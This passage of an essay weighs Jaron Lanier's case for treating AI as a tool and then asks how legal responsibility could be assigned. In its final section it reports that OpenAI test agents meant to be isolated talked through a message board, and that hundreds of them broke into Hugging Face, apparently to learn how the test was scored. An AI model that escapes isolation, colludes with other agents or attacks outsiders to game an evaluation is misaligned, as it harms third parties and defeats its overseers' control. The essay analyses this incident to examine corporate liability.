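Lanier's remedy is to "demote" the computer. He told UnHerd that people feel paralysed when they regard AI as an alien intelligence, but can ask whose work it used and who should fix it if they see it as a human collaboration. Rainer Rehak similarly argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that describing AI systems as agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them for their own purposes. He says complaints about a system's false statements should be brought against its operator.

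The advice about operators is good, but calling a system a tool doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. Toolmakers usually say the user is responsible for what happens. A company that describes its chatbot as "just a tool" can blame a customer for trusting it, which is close to what Air Canada did when it said Moffatt should have checked. Lanier set out his view in The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I.* He mentioned that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, liked the piece and said he mostly agreed with it, so an owner can apparently accept most of the argument without giving up any power.

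One of Lanier's own examples also supports describing systems accurately, even when that makes them sound more capable. He blames the two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max more on how Boeing sold its flight-correction software, trained pilots and withheld information than on the software's basic function. He thinks treating AI as a creature makes similar disasters more likely. But the pilots knew too little about what the software could do, and nobody had told them it was a creature.

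Descriptions that make AI sound less capable than it is can also hide dangers. In 2014 Lanier imagined cheap drones that kill people. He thought it didn't matter whether teenagers or an AI controlled them, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the world, so we should regulate that. This works for drones, but less well when the actuator is an ordinary internet connection, which nearly everyone has, and the danger comes from the skill of whatever is using it. Lanier has said that people could use AI to destroy themselves, but regulators can't judge that danger without finding out what the systems can do.

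Deferring to a machine is sometimes reasonable, since a system can be reliable without understanding anything. The presumption that computers work properly also had a sensible purpose. Computer evidence appears in huge numbers of routine cases, such as driving offences, and proving each time that every device was working would be slow and expensive. A fairer rule might keep the presumption for systems with a good record that outsiders can examine, and require whoever holds the error logs to disclose them.

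Lanier has reason to agree, because he complains that nobody can tell how good online recommendations are. He says Netflix's suggestions seem intelligent partly because most of what is available is watchable, and users never see what they would have chosen without them. Deference to a system is justified when someone has compared the choices people make with it to those they make without it.

Lanier's argument also doesn't show that machines lack intelligence. In 2014 he called AI a "fake thing" and said it would probably be less of a threat if it were real. In 2023 he was more careful, and described his case as pragmatic. He said that logic can't settle whether a machine has experiences, and that we should put our faith in people because the alternative leads to harm. This may be a good reason to design and advertise machines differently, but it isn't evidence about the machines. Some patients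 may come to harm if they stop questioning a brilliant doctor, but that doesn't make the doctor less brilliant. Similarly, people can profit from a belief whether or not it is true.

### Assigning responsibility without settling the question

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is hard to describe without words like "wanted", and philosophers could argue for years about whether such words are literally true of the agents.

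On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can examine that claim by asking what OpenAI knew about its agents, what precautions it took and what a careful company would have done. The court doesn't need to know whether the agents understood what they were doing, but it does need evidence about their abilities, because a company can hardly foresee an attack if it refuses to believe its agents could carry one out.

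The court hasn't ruled, so the suit shows how a state can frame such a claim, but not whether the claim will succeed. Still, the law has long taken this approach. It often holds owners responsible when their dogs bite and employers responsible for what their staff do at work, even though dogs and employees have minds. If a court decided that OpenAI's agents had minds too, that alone wouldn't excuse the company.
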